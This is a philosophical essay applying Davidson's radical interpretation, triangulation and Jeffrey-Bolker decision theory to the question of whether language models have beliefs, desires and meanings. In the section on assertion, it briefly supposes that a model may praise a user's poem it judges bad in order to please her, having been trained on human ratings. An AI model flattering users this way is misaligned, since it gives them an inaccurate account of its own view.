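Suzgun and colleagues, in *Language Models Cannot Reliably Distinguish Belief from Knowledge and Fact* (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2025), tested 24 models on 13,000 questions built from true and false statements. In one kind of question, the user says she believes something and then asks whether she believes it. The right answer is yes, even if the belief is false. GPT-4o was right 98.2% of the time when the statement was true and 64.4% when it was false. DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from over 90% to 14.4%.

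The models did much better when the false belief belonged to someone else. For questions like "James believes that p. Does James believe that p?", the newer models averaged 95% accuracy on false beliefs, compared with 62.6% when the belief was the user's own. The older models averaged 79% and 52.5%. Suzgun and colleagues also found that most models did not reliably treat truth as a requirement for knowledge.

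A model that had no idea that beliefs can be false should also do badly on the questions about James. The gap between the scores for James and for the user suggests instead that the models, which developers train to correct users' mistakes, correct the false statement when they should be answering the question about belief. The good scores for James don't prove much either, because a model can answer those questions by matching them to the sentence before. GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 are also well behind the models of late 2026, so their scores are a poor guide to how current models would do.

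How a model responds to correction is a better test of what Davidson had in mind. When ChatGPT accepts that Evans wrote *The Varieties of Reference*, it seems to distinguish between what it had said and what is true. ELIZA could have printed an apology too, so an interpreter would also need to see whether the model withdraws other claims it had based on the mistake, and whether it rejects corrections that are wrong. A model that did both across many topics would be treating its earlier statements as true or false independently of what either speaker says. Davidson would still have asked where it got the idea of a truth independent of both speakers, since he thought that people get it from triangulation.

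## Evidence from perception and a shared world

### Davidson's complaint about Turing's test

In 1950 Alan Turing proposed replacing the question "Can machines think?" with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, both out of sight, and tries to tell which is which. Turing predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of getting it right after five minutes. Language models now reliably pass short, controlled versions of the test, as Millière and Buckner (2026) note in *The Philosophy of Language Models*.

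In *Turing's test* (1990), Davidson argued that passing the test does not show that a computer thinks. He held that a computer thinks only if it means something by its answers, and that the interrogator cannot find out whether it does. She can tell that the replies are good English and suit her questions, but not which objects or events prompt them. Quine's linguist could not have begun to translate "Gavagai!" if she had only read it on a screen in another room.

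Davidson objected that Turing hid too much of what can be observed from outside the machine, including the things around it and its past interactions with those things and with other speakers. Unlike the many critics who accuse Turing of ignoring what goes on inside the machine, Davidson was content to judge it from the outside. Akoğlan (2024), in *Dil, Düşünce ve Turing* ("Language, Thought and Turing"), applies Davidson's objection to modern chatbots and concludes that even sophisticated language models do not overcome it.

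Whether that is right depends on what a shared world contributes to thought. Davidson used the term "triangulation" for two contributions. A shared world helps determine which of a thought's many causes the thought is about, and it gives the thinker the idea of objective truth, that things are a certain way regardless of what anyone believes. A machine might have enough contact with the world for one of these but not the other.

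### Which cause is a thought about?

Ludwig (2020), in *Triangulating on Thought and Norms*, illustrates the problem of which cause a remark is about with a woman watching the news who says that there is fighting in a distant city. The fighting caused her remark, but so did the television station, the cable box, the light from the screen and the stimulation of her eyes. We take her remark to be about the fighting. Davidson thought that nothing about her alone could make it about the fighting, however complex her reactions, because all of these are equally causes of what she says.

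A second person helps identify what a speaker is talking about, because the causal chains leading to their two responses can share an object. Montminy (2003), in *Triangulation, Objectivity and the Ambiguity Problem*, imagines a Robinson Crusoe who has lived alone all his life and says "banana" when he sees one. Then Friday arrives. Both men find bananas similar to one another, and Friday also finds Robinson's responses to bananas similar to one another. The light reaching each man's eyes causes only his own response, but the banana causes both, so on Davidson's account they are talking about the banana.

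The causal chains often have more than one cause in common. When two people watch television together, their shared causes include the light in front of the screen, the set, the signal in the cable and, as Ludwig points out, everything else back to the Big Bang. Davidson suggested choosing the nearest shared cause, but then their conversation would be about the light.

Montminy objects more generally that Robinson's word "banana" could be interpreted as referring to stimulations that come from bananas, rather than to bananas themselves. "Ripe" would then mean "coming from something ripe", and the other words would change to match. Every banana could in principle stimulate somebody's senses, and "banana" would refer only to stimulations that really come from bananas, so each of Robinson's sentences would be true in exactly the same circumstances as before. Friday's arrival does not rule out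 this interpretation, because Friday's words can be reinterpreted in the same way, as can the phrase "the common cause of our responses".

Montminy does not conclude that nobody thinks. Davidson already accepted that different assignments of reference can fit all the evidence, and he never took this to show that people have no thoughts. So if an interpreter cannot decide whether the solitary Robinson is thinking about bananas or stimulations, that is no reason to deny that he has thoughts. Likewise, an interpreter who cannot decide whether a language model's word "banana" refers to bananas or to what bananas lead people to write has found another case of indeterminacy. Showing that the model has no beliefs would require a further argument.

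### Where the idea of error comes from

Davidson illustrates objective truth with a man who thinks he has a coin in his pocket and is surprised to find that he doesn't. The man realises that his belief was false, so he has the idea of a fact that does not depend on his believing it. To explain where this idea comes from, Davidson imagined being bolted to the ground and unable to work out how far away a tree was, because that takes sightings from two places. He thought a solitary creature is similarly limited, with only one view of things and no other to compare it with. Another speaker supplies a second view, and an interpreter sometimes has to count that view as mistaken, as when someone calls a hat a rabbit.

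But a person can also discover a mistake alone, through further observation. In *Triangulation Triangulated* (2011), Ludwig describes seeing a man on a hillside, walking closer, and finding only a small, withered tree. Men do not turn into trees, so one of the two beliefs must be false. In Montminy's example, Robinson throws a stone into his pond, as he has often done before, and expects it to sink. He notices that he was wrong when the stone bounces off the frozen surface.

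The philosopher Claudine Verheggen replies that the two jobs belong together. On her reading of Davidson, words come to be about definite things only when speakers who already grasp the difference between truth and error talk to one another about what is around them. Robinson's surprise at the pond would then not count, because nothing has yet determined what his thoughts about the pond are about. Ludwig thinks this develops Davidson's ideas faithfully but suspects the argument is circular. It assumes that publicly observable facts determine what a creature thinks, and Davidson supports that assumption by relying on the claim that thought requires language, which the argument was supposed to establish.

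### Swampman

Davidson also cared about how a creature came to respond as it does. In a story he published in 1987, lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp and by chance creates an exact physical replica of him. The replica, Swampman, walks away and greets Davidson's friends. Davidson held that Swampman does not speak a language or have any thoughts, because he has no history of interacting with the things his words seem to be about. For example, Swampman cannot recognise the friends, because he has never met them.

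This is an awkward verdict for an interpretationist, because a radical interpreter would find Swampman exactly as easy to interpret as Davidson. Ludwig makes the related point that an interpreter is trying to explain what a creature is disposed to say and do, including in many situations that will never arise, so the creature's current state matters, not how it came to be in that state.

Montminy imagines Robinson looking at a banana and saying "banana" shortly before he first meets Friday, and then an otherwise identical moment after they have met. Davidson has to say that Robinson's word is about a banana only in the second case, and it is hard to see why. Montminy concludes that Davidson's arguments show at most that a thinker must be *able* to triangulate, though some other kind of history with the environment might still be necessary.

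This disagreement matters a lot for language models because it determines what evidence the interpreter needs. If thought requires a history of triangulation, she has to investigate how developers trained the model, and in pretraining nobody points at anything. If the ability to triangulate is enough, she can give the model input from a camera today and see how it responds.

### What missing connections take away

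Kuczynski (2005), in *Davidson on Turing*, argues that even if Davidson is right that a machine cannot think about things it has no causal connection with, it could still have other thoughts. He describes "Robo-John", which behaves exactly like a man called John but might have come together by accident in a sandstorm. Robo-John cannot mean Plato by "Plato". But Kuczynski argues that having the concept of a leg means knowing what legs do, and that mathematics does not depend on contact with any particular object. Nobody would call a brain in a vat stupid if it exactly matched Einstein's, even though it would be unable to think about Socrates.

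The brain in the vat is persuasive partly because we imagine it having experiences, and Kuczynski appeals to what happens when people dream. We can't assume that a computer has experiences, and Kuczynski leaves open whether Turing's machine thinks. But the point about mathematics doesn't depend on the brain example. An interpreter can find out what a model means by "prime" from text alone, by asking it which numbers are prime and why, without having to see an object such as a rabbit. Davidson would have resisted the idea that a creature could start with numbers, because he regarded conversation about things in plain view as the basis of all other communication. Still, his method gives her far better evidence about a text-only model's arithmetic than about its views on the weather.

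### What a text-only model shares with its user

A user and a text-only model share the text. If the user pastes in a poem and asks whether the second verse rhymes, the poem causes both her own response and the model's. She can change a word and see whether the model's answer changes. This is a small but real case of triangulation, as far as picking out a cause is concerned. Their inputs differ slightly, because she sees letters and the model receives tokens, which is one reason older models often miscounted the r's in "strawberry".

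If the poem describes a river, however, the user may have walked beside it, while the river affects the model only through what people have written. If a landslide blocks the river tonight, the user's answers will change once she has seen it, but the model will go on describing the old course until somebody gives it a report. The interpreter therefore has some reason to say that the model is responding to the writing rather than to the river. This reason isn't decisive by itself, because it also applies to a person who knows the river only from books.

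Text is a better source of the idea of error, at least if Ludwig and Montminy are right that a solitary thinker can acquire it. Ludwig's other example is someone who relies on a calculation, runs into trouble, and goes back to check it. A model can do this without senses. It can state that a proof works, recheck the steps, find a division by zero, and withdraw the claim. But it has no equivalent of walking closer to a river to check a claim about it, and can only compare one piece of writing with another.

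### Borrowing reference from other speakers

We can talk about Aristotle even though nobody alive has met him. The philosopher Saul Kripke explained this by a chain of speakers leading back to Aristotle, each of whom picked up the name from an earlier one. Speakers don't need knowledge of the person they name, so someone whose only belief about Einstein is that he invented the atomic bomb still refers to Einstein and has a false belief about him. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen (2024) argue that a language model's words can refer in the same way if the model counts as a member of the linguistic community. According to Millière and Buckner, this has become the first major line of reply to people who call the models' output meaningless.

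Kripke also required that a speaker intend to use a name for the same thing as the person she got it from, a condition that is hard for a model to meet. If I name my dog after Fidel Castro, I don't have this intention, so when I call the dog, the name refers to him and not to the politician. Steffen Koch (2025) thinks that a model can do without the intention. In a passage quoted in Green's *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, he argues that engineers build models to apply words "in just the same way" as the texts the models learned from. On his view, this design ensures the continuity that intentions ensure in people.

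Green doubts that models learn words the way people do. A network represents words by lists of numbers that reflect their statistical distribution, and there is little evidence that children learn words like that. One of the texts a model learns from may record somebody looking at a beach ball and calling it red, which a model without eyes cannot do. Green prefers an argument with weaker assumptions, based on what the philosopher J. L. Austin called a *phatic act*, which means uttering words as words of a language, with sensitivity to its grammar. Green can say "Mbwa anabweka", Swahili for "the dog barks", without knowing what it means, and if the dog is barking, his words are true. Language models are plainly sensitive to grammar, so their words have their usual meanings.

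This is convincing about what the words mean, but little follows from it about belief. A man who repeats a Swahili sentence he does not understand has uttered words that mean "the dog barks", but he has not said that the dog barks, and he may have no idea that there is a dog.

In *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, Grindrod (2024) doubts that pretraining gives a model mental states about the world, but argues that its words can have meaning anyway. He borrows the philosopher Gareth Evans's distinction between producers and consumers of a naming practice. *Producers* can deal directly with whatever bears the name, recognise it, and add information about it. *Consumers* use the name by relying on the information that producers supply, and they refer just as successfully. Everyone is a consumer of the names of the dead, but language models are unusual in being consumers of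 every word they use.

If a model borrows the meanings of its words from the linguistic community, a radical interpreter no longer has to work out its meanings and beliefs together. She can use the sentences it consistently accepts to work out its beliefs. Davidson would have rejected this shortcut, because he thought that Mrs Malaprop's words mean what she intends rather than what the dictionary says. Even with the shortcut, the interpreter has to show that the model holds its sentences true; Green's man does not hold his Swahili sentence true. That requires the kind of evidence that came from questioning a model about Marsh and Pell.

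### Reference by design

In *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, Wheeler accepts Koch's conclusion but rejects his account. He argues that training treats people's posts only as data about sequences of words, much as someone counting how often "and" occurs in philosophy books can ignore what Kant meant. So a model does not inherit reference from individual posts. Wheeler argues instead that its text has meaning because its makers designed the model to give true answers. A thermostat that reads 70.3°F displays a truth although it has no intentions. When a bank's computer writes to "Samuel", the name refers to a particular customer, even if he shares his email account with a son called Samuel and no employee has either of them in mind.

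The comparison with counting is weak because a count of "and" discards nearly all of the books' content, whereas training preserves much of it. Wheeler himself holds that a trained model has implicitly absorbed a conception of the world. He also cites ChatGPT's agreement about how it works, but this adds little because its descriptions of itself come largely from published accounts.

Wheeler also considers a model that, like Swampman, arises by accident, with the same weights as a real one. He thinks its output would not be true or false, because it would not derive from people's writing or designers' purposes. Design can therefore explain why a company's chatbot gives real information and its accidental twin does not. But the thermostat example shows that design is not evidence that either of them believes anything. In a closing remark on Davidson's triangle, Wheeler suggests that a model's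 training on human writing gives it a "virtual shared world". An interpreter can consult that writing too, but she can't learn from it whether the model would notice if the writing were wrong.

### Inferring the world from text

Many critics of language models appeal to what the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad called the *grounding problem*. Someone who tried to learn Chinese from a Chinese dictionary would find each unknown symbol defined by other unknown symbols, and would never connect them to the things they stand for. In 2020 Emily Bender and Alexander Koller gave another version of the problem. Two people on separate islands communicate by telegraph, and a highly intelligent octopus taps the cable until it can imitate either of them. Then one of the people invents a catapult and asks for advice about it. Bender and Koller think the octopus will not know how to answer, because it has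 only ever had access to the signals.

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), Goldstein and Levinstein have no firm opinion about the octopus, but they think the objection assumes too simple a connection between thoughts and things. Cats cause people to write about cats, and that writing changes a model's weights, so a long causal chain connects cats to the model. A representation also need not be caused by the thing it represents. A low barometer reading represents a coming storm, although a fall in air pressure causes both.

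They also argue that a capable enough system could infer what produced its text, as physicists infer particles that they cannot see. There is some experimental support for this from Adam Shai and colleagues (2024), who trained transformers, the type of network behind language models, on symbols from artificial processes with hidden states. A simple example shows what an ideal predictor of such a process has to do. Suppose a hidden switch is either up or down. When it is up, a machine prints A nine times out of ten, and when it is down, the machine prints B nine times out of ten. After each letter there is a 20% chance that the switch flips. Someone who starts with no idea of its position and sees an A should be 90% confident that the switch was up. Allowing for a flip, she should be 74% confident that it is up now. A second A raises this to 78%. In general, if b(s) is her probability that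 the process is in state s, then after seeing the symbol x her new probability for each state s′ is

> b′(s′) = Σₛ b(s) × P(x, s′ | s) ÷ P(x),

where P(x, s′ | s) is the chance that a process in state s produces x and moves to s′, and P(x) is how probable she thought x was. Each set of such probabilities is a point in a geometrical space, and the points that an ideal predictor can reach form a characteristic pattern. Shai and colleagues found the same pattern in the activity of their networks. The training had only ever rewarded predicting the next symbol.

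So a network can keep track of hidden causes. This is a good reply to the claim that predicting text leaves no room for information about what lies behind it. But the As and Bs don't show that the hidden cause is a switch. A clerk whose moods changed with the same probabilities would produce the same letters and leave the network in the same state. This kind of inference recovers how the hidden causes are organised but not what they are. Natural language has far more structure, but Hattiangadi and Schoubye's English* raises the same difficulty there. Goldstein and Levinstein accept that matching structure may not be enough to determine reference and suggest combining it with other conditions. One obvious candidate is the history of the text, since people wrote about cats because there were cats.

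It is still unclear whether internal states shaped by training to predict words are about the world at all. Grindrod observes that a network could learn to predict an elaborate artificial language whose words stood for nothing. Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière answer that later training rewards factual accuracy, which gives some of the network's internal states the function of representing the world accurately. Grindrod finds it odd that such a minor stage could make the difference, given how impressive GPT-3 was without it. Describing later training as minor fits the models he had in mind better than current ones. Millière and Buckner report that the most advanced models now go through an extra stage that teaches them to reason step by step, and that these models consistently do better at reasoning tasks. When the reward depends on whether a program runs or a calculation is correct,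 it depends on more than somebody's choice of words.

### Cameras, robots and shared files

Goldstein and Levinstein also point out that the grounding objection applies only to systems that receive nothing but text. Models such as GPT-4o and Gemini process pictures and words together, so a photograph of a cat and the word "cat" can have related representations. On Mollo and Millière's view, however, neither senses nor a body is necessary or sufficient for representing the world, because what matters is whether training selected for such representation. Davidson's interpreter, by contrast, needs to see what the model responds to, so each new connection between the model and the world gives her more evidence.

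Suppose a user photographs a mug on her desk and asks a model what it is. Like Quine's linguist with the rabbit, an interpreter can swap the mug for a bowl, or cover the handle, and see which changes affect the answer. With a single photograph, she may wonder whether the model is talking about the mug or the picture, just as Ludwig wondered about the television. A live camera helps because she can walk around the mug with it, so that the picture changes while the answer stays the same. Montminy would say that this does not rule out a long list of different pictures as the cause, but he says the same about Robinson's eyesight. So it is not obviously harder to pick out a cause for a model with a camera than for a person.

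The interpreter has to make these changes because a model may answer correctly about an ordinary picture without using the picture. In *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025), An Vo and colleagues altered images of familiar things, such as by adding a fifth leg to a dog or a fourth stripe to an Adidas-like logo. When they asked leading models of the time to count the legs or stripes, average accuracy was about 17%. A model that counts four legs on a five-legged dog is relying on what dogs are usually like. Later models may well do better, which anyone can check by showing them altered pictures.

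The ability to look again at an image might supply the idea of error, which a still image alone does not, since it offers only one view. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, could crop and enlarge parts of an image while working out an answer, which is close to Ludwig's walk up the hillside. If a model reports four legs, enlarges the picture, and then says that its earlier count was wrong, it has compared how things seemed with how they turned out. Simply replacing "four" with "five" would be much weaker evidence of such a comparison.

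Robots can also act on the objects they perceive. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics, introduced in 2025, is a version of Gemini that takes in camera images and instructions and controls a robot's arms. If someone moves a block while an arm is reaching for it, the arm has to follow the block, and a person in the room can watch both. She can point at things, name them, and see whether the robot picks up the right one. The robot's response to her pointing and her response to its choice complete Davidson's triangle, so this is about as good as the evidence for a common cause can get.

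A robot also discovers some mistakes without help, as when it lifts a jug that looked empty and finds it full. But adjusting its grip is not enough to show that it has the idea of error, for the same reason that Davidson was unimpressed by a well-regulated bathtub. It would be better evidence if the robot then reported that it had taken the jug to be empty and stopped relying on conclusions it had drawn from that.

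For many users, the world they share with a model consists of files. Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which both appeared in 2025, can open a user's files, edit them and run the programs in them. When the user and the agent read the same line of code, an interpreter can easily identify what both are responding to. Almost no steps separate the line from the text that reaches the network, and the interpreter can consult a complete record of what the agent received, which no field linguist has ever had. But the agent's contact is only with the files. If one of them lists rainfall in Bergen, the agent has access to the list, and any beliefs it has about the rain depend on the people who read the gauge.

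Shared files are perhaps most useful for testing whether an agent has the idea of error. Suppose an agent says that a function returns the time in London, and the user insists that it returns local time. They run the program, and the agent turns out to be right. In another case the user is right and the agent gives way. If the agent changes its mind when the program proves it wrong, and not just because the user objects, it is treating the answer as independent of what either of them says. Davidson thought that people get the idea of objective truth from exchanges much like this one. He could reply that the agent did not get the idea here, since its weights stay the same throughout, and that it had no such exchanges before training ended. On Montminy's view this would not matter, because the agent only has to be able to take part in them.

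## How beliefs and desires are computed from choices

### Why an assertion is weak evidence on its own

A user shows a model a poem she has written, and the model replies that it is very good. There is little doubt that the reply is about the poem. But the model would give the same reply whether it believed the poem was good and wanted to give an honest opinion, or believed the poem was bad and wanted to please her. The second is a realistic possibility because assistants are trained partly on people's ratings, and people tend to like praise.

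An assertion is an action, so it depends on what the speaker wants as well as what he believes. In *Problems of Rationality*, Davidson (2004) argues that an interpreter cannot tell that someone holds a sentence true without assuming a good deal about his purposes. Davidson's earlier method started from the sentences a speaker holds true. He replaced it with a "unified theory", in which the interpreter works out beliefs, desires and meanings together from the speaker's preferences.

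The philosopher Robert Stalnaker's definitions of desire and belief show the same dependence, since each refers to the other state. To desire that P is to be inclined "to act in ways that would tend to bring it about that P" if one's beliefs were true, as quoted in Atheist Ethicist's *On Desire 2018. Part 02* (2018). To believe that P is, roughly, to be disposed to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if P and one's other beliefs were true. If a man takes an umbrella, we can infer that he believes it will rain only if we assume he wants to stay dry, and we can infer that desire only if we assume he has some such belief about the weather.

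In one objection, which Atheist Ethicist takes from the philosopher Graham Oddie, a demon puts a chip in a man's brain that makes him turn on any radio he thinks he can reach. He seems to fit the definition of wanting radios to be on, yet he may see nothing good about it. An interpreter could find this out by looking at his other choices, such as whether he would pay for batteries. Similarly, a model that ends every reply by offering more help may have learned that habit in training without acquiring any wider preference for being helpful.

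### Bets, and why Davidson gave them up

A person chooses a bet because of how much he values the prizes and how likely he thinks he is to win them. In the 1920s Frank Ramsey showed that an observer who sees only the person's choices can work out both. The observer first looks for an event that the person considers as likely as not. Suppose he prefers a horse to a cow, but doesn't care whether he gets the horse if it snows and the cow if it doesn't, or the reverse. If he also doesn't care about snow itself, he must give it a probability of one half. The observer can use this event to construct bets that measure how much he values other things, and then measure his *credences*, or degrees of belief, in everything else.

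Davidson tried to measure people's values and credences in this way at Stanford in the 1950s, with Patrick Suppes and Sidney Siegel. Pol-Vincent Harnay and Pétronille Rème describe the difficulties in Argumenta's *One Hundred Years of Donald Davidson* (2017). The experimenters used a die marked with nonsense syllables, but some subjects still became attached to a syllable, for instance after it had come up three times in a row. Runs of wins or losses also made people optimistic or pessimistic about later bets. The team responded by delaying the payoffs and switching between three dice. Wording was a harder problem. The psychologist Ward Edwards had tested whether people chose differently when a bet's description listed the losses before the gains, and Davidson came to think such effects pointed to a deeper problem. An experimenter who describes a bet assumes she knows what her words mean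 to the subject, which a radical interpreter isn't entitled to assume.

The decision theory of the American philosopher Richard Jeffrey does without bets. It gives each proposition a *desirability*, which measures how good it would be for the proposition to be true. Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, uses the example of a swim with friends, during which the swimmer may or may not get cramp. If she thinks there is a 10% chance of cramp, and gives a swim with cramp a desirability of −10 and a swim without it 5, the desirability of the swim is 0.1 × (−10) + 0.9 × 5 = 3.5. In general, for any A and B that cannot both be true,

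> Des(A or B) = [P(A) × Des(A) + P(B) × Des(B)] ÷ [P(A) + P(B)].

Someone who thought a cramp more likely would find the same swim less desirable, so a person's ranking of propositions contains information about his beliefs as well as his desires.

Jeffrey's propositions already have meanings. Davidson replaces them with sentences that the interpreter does not yet understand. His data are which of two sentences the speaker would rather were true, and the interpreter can know this without knowing what either sentence means. It is less clear how she would observe it. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson point out in *Radical Interpretation and Decision Theory* that a speaker might pick one sentence over another because he believes it, not because he wants it to be true. Davidson answers that if the interpreter starts with the wrong test for preference, her results will make no sense and she can try a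 different one.

### Finding a logical word

A tautology, such as "the ferry is running or it isn't", is true whatever happens, so its truth is neither good news nor bad. Jeffrey therefore gives it a desirability of 0. Putting not-A in place of B in his formula then yields

> P(A) × Des(A) + P(not-A) × Des(not-A) = 0.

It follows that A and not-A cannot both be better than a tautology, or both worse. If learning that the ferry is running would be good news, learning that it isn't running can't also be good news. An interpreter can look for this pattern in a speaker's preferences before she understands anything he says.

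Davidson uses the pattern to find the speaker's expression for "not both". Logicians call this connective the Sheffer stroke and can use it to define "not", "and", "or" and all similar connectives. Suppose the speaker joins sentences with the word "zan". If "zan" means "not both", then "p zan p" means that p is false, and "q zan (q zan q)" is a tautology. So the speaker should not prefer both p and "p zan p" to "q zan (q zan q)", or rank both below it. If this is true of all his sentences, and "p zan p" is not equally desirable for every p, Davidson concludes that "zan" means "not both".

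According to Rabinowicz, in *Preference Logic and Radical Interpretation*, this was Davidson's third attempt. In the second, he looked for the speaker's expression for "one or the other but not both", assuming that the desirability of such a sentence always lies between those of its two parts. The logician Stig Kanger showed him that it need not. Suppose one of three equally likely things will happen, with desirabilities of 0, 2 and 3. Then "the first or the second" has a desirability of 1, and "the first or the third" has 1.5. Exactly one of these sentences is true if the second or third thing happens, so joining them with "one or the other but not both" gives a sentence with a desirability of 2.5, higher than either part.

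Rabinowicz finds gaps in the final version as well. If "zan" meant "neither ... nor", then "q zan (q zan q)" would be a contradiction. Jeffrey's ranking excludes contradictions, so the test could never fail. The interpreter therefore has to check that the speaker ranks this sentence. An expression meaning "it is impossible that both" might also pass. For such cases, Rabinowicz suggests that the interpreter adopt the hypothesis anyway and revisit it if the rest of the interpretation fails.

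This pattern is useful as a check even for a model that writes English. If the model gets the meanings of its words from English speakers, an interpreter can assume that "not" means not and measure credences directly. But if the model ranked both "the ferry is running" and "the ferry is not running" above a tautology, the interpreter would have to conclude that it uses "not" strangely or has no coherent preference about the ferry.

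### Computing credences and desirabilities

Since P(not-A) is 1 − P(A), the last formula gives the credence directly:

> P(A) = −Des(not-A) ÷ [Des(A) − Des(not-A)].

Let A be "the ferry is running". If its desirability is 3 and the desirability of its negation is −1, the speaker's credence in A is 1 ÷ 4, or 0.25. News that the ferry isn't running would disappoint him only slightly, because he already expects it.

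The interpreter starts with only a ranking, not with numbers like 3 and −1, but a ranking is enough to compare some credences. Suppose the speaker considers "the ferry is running" and "the market is open" equally good, and better than a tautology, but thinks it would be worse for the market to be closed than for the ferry not to be running. Then he must think it more likely that the market is open than that the ferry is running. If the desirability of a closed market is −3, his credence that it is open is 3 ÷ 6, or 0.5. Comparisons between longer sentences, built with "and" and "or", narrow the numbers down further. The mathematician Ethan Bolker proved that if a ranking meets certain conditions, at least one assignment of credences and desirabilities reproduces all of it.

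### From credences to meanings

The interpreter now knows the speaker's credence in every sentence but not what most of the sentences mean. She works this out as the linguist did with "Gavagai!", except that she uses credences. If the speaker's credence in a sentence is high when the coffee is ready and low when it isn't, Davidson would have her tentatively take the sentence to mean that the coffee is ready.

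The interpreter needs a different sort of evidence for sentences about things nobody can see directly. She can work out how strongly the speaker takes one sentence, S, to support another, R, by dividing the speaker's credence in "R and S" by the speaker's credence in S. Rabinowicz quotes an example from Davidson in which the interpreter has tentatively taken one sentence to mean that there is a patter on the roof. If the speaker finds a second sentence much more probable given the first, the second may mean that it is raining. Davidson thought this kind of evidence requires credences, because a record of which sentences a speaker accepts does not show how strongly one supports another.

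An interpreter could do something similar with a coding agent by changing a log file and seeing how the agent's credence in "the tests passed" changes. She would have far fewer such opportunities with a text-only model, so the method still depends on a shared world. Davidson wanted to show that an interpreter could in principle work out beliefs, desires and meanings together, without knowing any of them first. He did not think that people actually learn to understand one another this way.

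### Another answer that fits equally well

Bolker's conditions guarantee that some assignment fits the speaker's preferences, but usually many do. Take the credences and desirabilities computed above and change them all as follows:

> P′ = P × (1 + 0.2 × Des)
>
> Des′ = Des ÷ (1 + 0.2 × Des)

For the ferry, the results are:

| | Original assignment | New assignment |
|---|---|---|
| Credence that it is running | 0.25 | 0.40 |
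| Credence that it isn't | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| Desirability of its running | 3 | 1.875 |
| Desirability of its not running | −1 | −1.25 |

The new credences still add up to 1, and the new numbers satisfy the formula for A and not-A, since 0.40 × 1.875 and 0.60 × 1.25 are both 0.75. The change also leaves P × Des the same for every sentence, so Jeffrey's formula still holds for sentences built with "or". Provided that no original desirability was −5 or lower, the order of desirabilities is unchanged, and so is every preference. On the original assignment, the speaker thinks the ferry is unlikely to be running, and the good news would be three times as good as the bad news would be bad. On the new one, he thinks it is fairly likely to be running, and the good news would be only one and a half times as good as the bad news would be bad.

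Bolker also proved exactly how much freedom there is. As Broome sets out the result, when tautologies have a desirability of 0, two assignments fit the same preferences if and only if there are constants a and c such that

> P′ = P × (1 + c × Des) and Des′ = a × Des ÷ (1 + c × Des),

where a is positive and 1 + c × Des is positive for every sentence. The constant a only changes the unit in which we measure desirability. The change above has a = 1 and c = 0.2, so the theorem permits it.

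Davidson was content with this, and his comparison with Celsius and Fahrenheit suggests why. But switching between those scales never changes which of two days is warmer, whereas switching between these assignments can change which of two things a speaker thinks more likely. Suppose the speaker doesn't care whether it rained in Lima last Tuesday, and his credence that it did is 0.30. Because the rain's desirability is 0, this credence is still 0.30 on the new assignment. He therefore thinks the rain more likely than the ferry on the original assignment, and less likely on the new one. If only what all adequate interpretations have in common is real, there is no fact about which he thinks more likely.

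Hattiangadi and Stefánsson find that unacceptable, because they assume that such facts normally exist. In their example, a woman called Karla considers the proposition that it will snow in London and she will have a successful career, and the same proposition with Copenhagen in place of London. They hold that her preferences can't settle which she thinks more likely, but this is true only if she cares which city gets the snow. The alternative assignments that Bolker's theorem allows multiply each credence by an amount that depends only on desirability, so if she finds the two propositions equally desirable, every assignment ranks their likelihood in the same order. The indeterminacy affects comparisons between propositions that she values differently. This is still a serious problem for anyone interpreting a model, because preferences alone may not show whether the model is optimistic about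 the outcomes it wants.

### What would settle the numbers

The more widely a subject's desirabilities vary, the narrower the range of possible credences. If the desirabilities run from −2 to 4, the constant c can be anything between −0.25 and 0.5, and the credence about the ferry can be anything between about 0.06 and 0.63. If they run from −100 to 100, that credence must be between about 0.24 and 0.26. If they have no limit in either direction, c must be 0 and the credence exactly 0.25. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson doubt that people have such unlimited preferences and find it implausible that anyone would need them to have beliefs.

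Bets would also give a unique answer, because an experimenter can attach any prize to any event. As Broome notes, some of these bets are causally impossible. A coin toss cannot determine tomorrow's weather, so the subject would have to imagine that it could. Bets also bring back the problem of wording, though this matters less with a model if the interpreter may assume that the model uses English words with their usual meanings.

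A third possibility is to learn one credence in some other way. If the interpreter knows how likely the speaker thinks it is that the ferry is running, and he isn't indifferent about whether it is, she can calculate c, which fixes all his other credences. She might get this first credence from the principle of charity, for instance by assuming that he gives a fair coin a probability of one half of landing heads. Rabinowicz objects to using charity so early, since she doesn't yet know which of his sentences is about the coin. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson add that charity is hard to apply later, because she doesn't know which sentences he holds true until she has settled his credences. These objections are strong if she has to finish each stage before starting the next. She could instead keep the whole range of credences open and look for the combination of credences and meanings that makes the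 speaker most reasonable overall. Davidson's holism is already a reason to do this, though more than one combination may survive.

### Choosing an act and welcoming the news

Jeffrey's theory concerns what a person would like to be true, while an interpreter mostly sees what the person chooses to do. Broome discusses a case in which these differ. You and your twin each decide separately whether to act nicely or nastily. If you are both nice, you get 5 each, and if you are both nasty, you get 1 each. If only one of you is nasty, that one gets 7 and the other gets nothing. Your twin thinks very much as you do, so suppose there is a 90% chance that she will do the same as you. The desirability of your acting nicely is then 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 0 = 4.5, and that of your acting nastily is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 7 = 1.6. You should therefore be pleased to learn that you are going to be nice. But your choice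 does not influence hers, and you get more by being nasty whatever she does, so most decision theorists conclude that a self-interested person should be nasty.

A causal decision theorist may choose to act nastily toward a similar agent without preferring that "I act nastily" be true, so an interpreter who infers that preference from the choice will get the agent's desirabilities wrong. The same problem arises when two copies of a language model play a game, which makes the model's choice there a poor guide to what it would like to be true. An interpreter can avoid the problem by favoring choices whose outcomes do not depend on how similar agents choose.

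### What the method demands of a subject

The demands are the same for a person and a model:

- The subject can compare any two sentences. When two things are very different, Rabinowicz notes, a person may neither prefer one to the other nor be indifferent between them.
- The preferences are transitive, so that someone who prefers s to t and t to u also prefers s to u. Rabinowicz expects failures when options differ in several respects and people compare them two at a time.
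- When A and B cannot both be true and the subject prefers A to B, "A or B" ranks between them.
- Sentences that are logically equivalent rank equally, however long or awkward they are. Nobody can recognise every such equivalence.
- The preferences stay the same while the interpreter collects them. As Argumenta's contributors report, Davidson later asked how his team could have known that the experiment itself was not changing its subjects' preferences.

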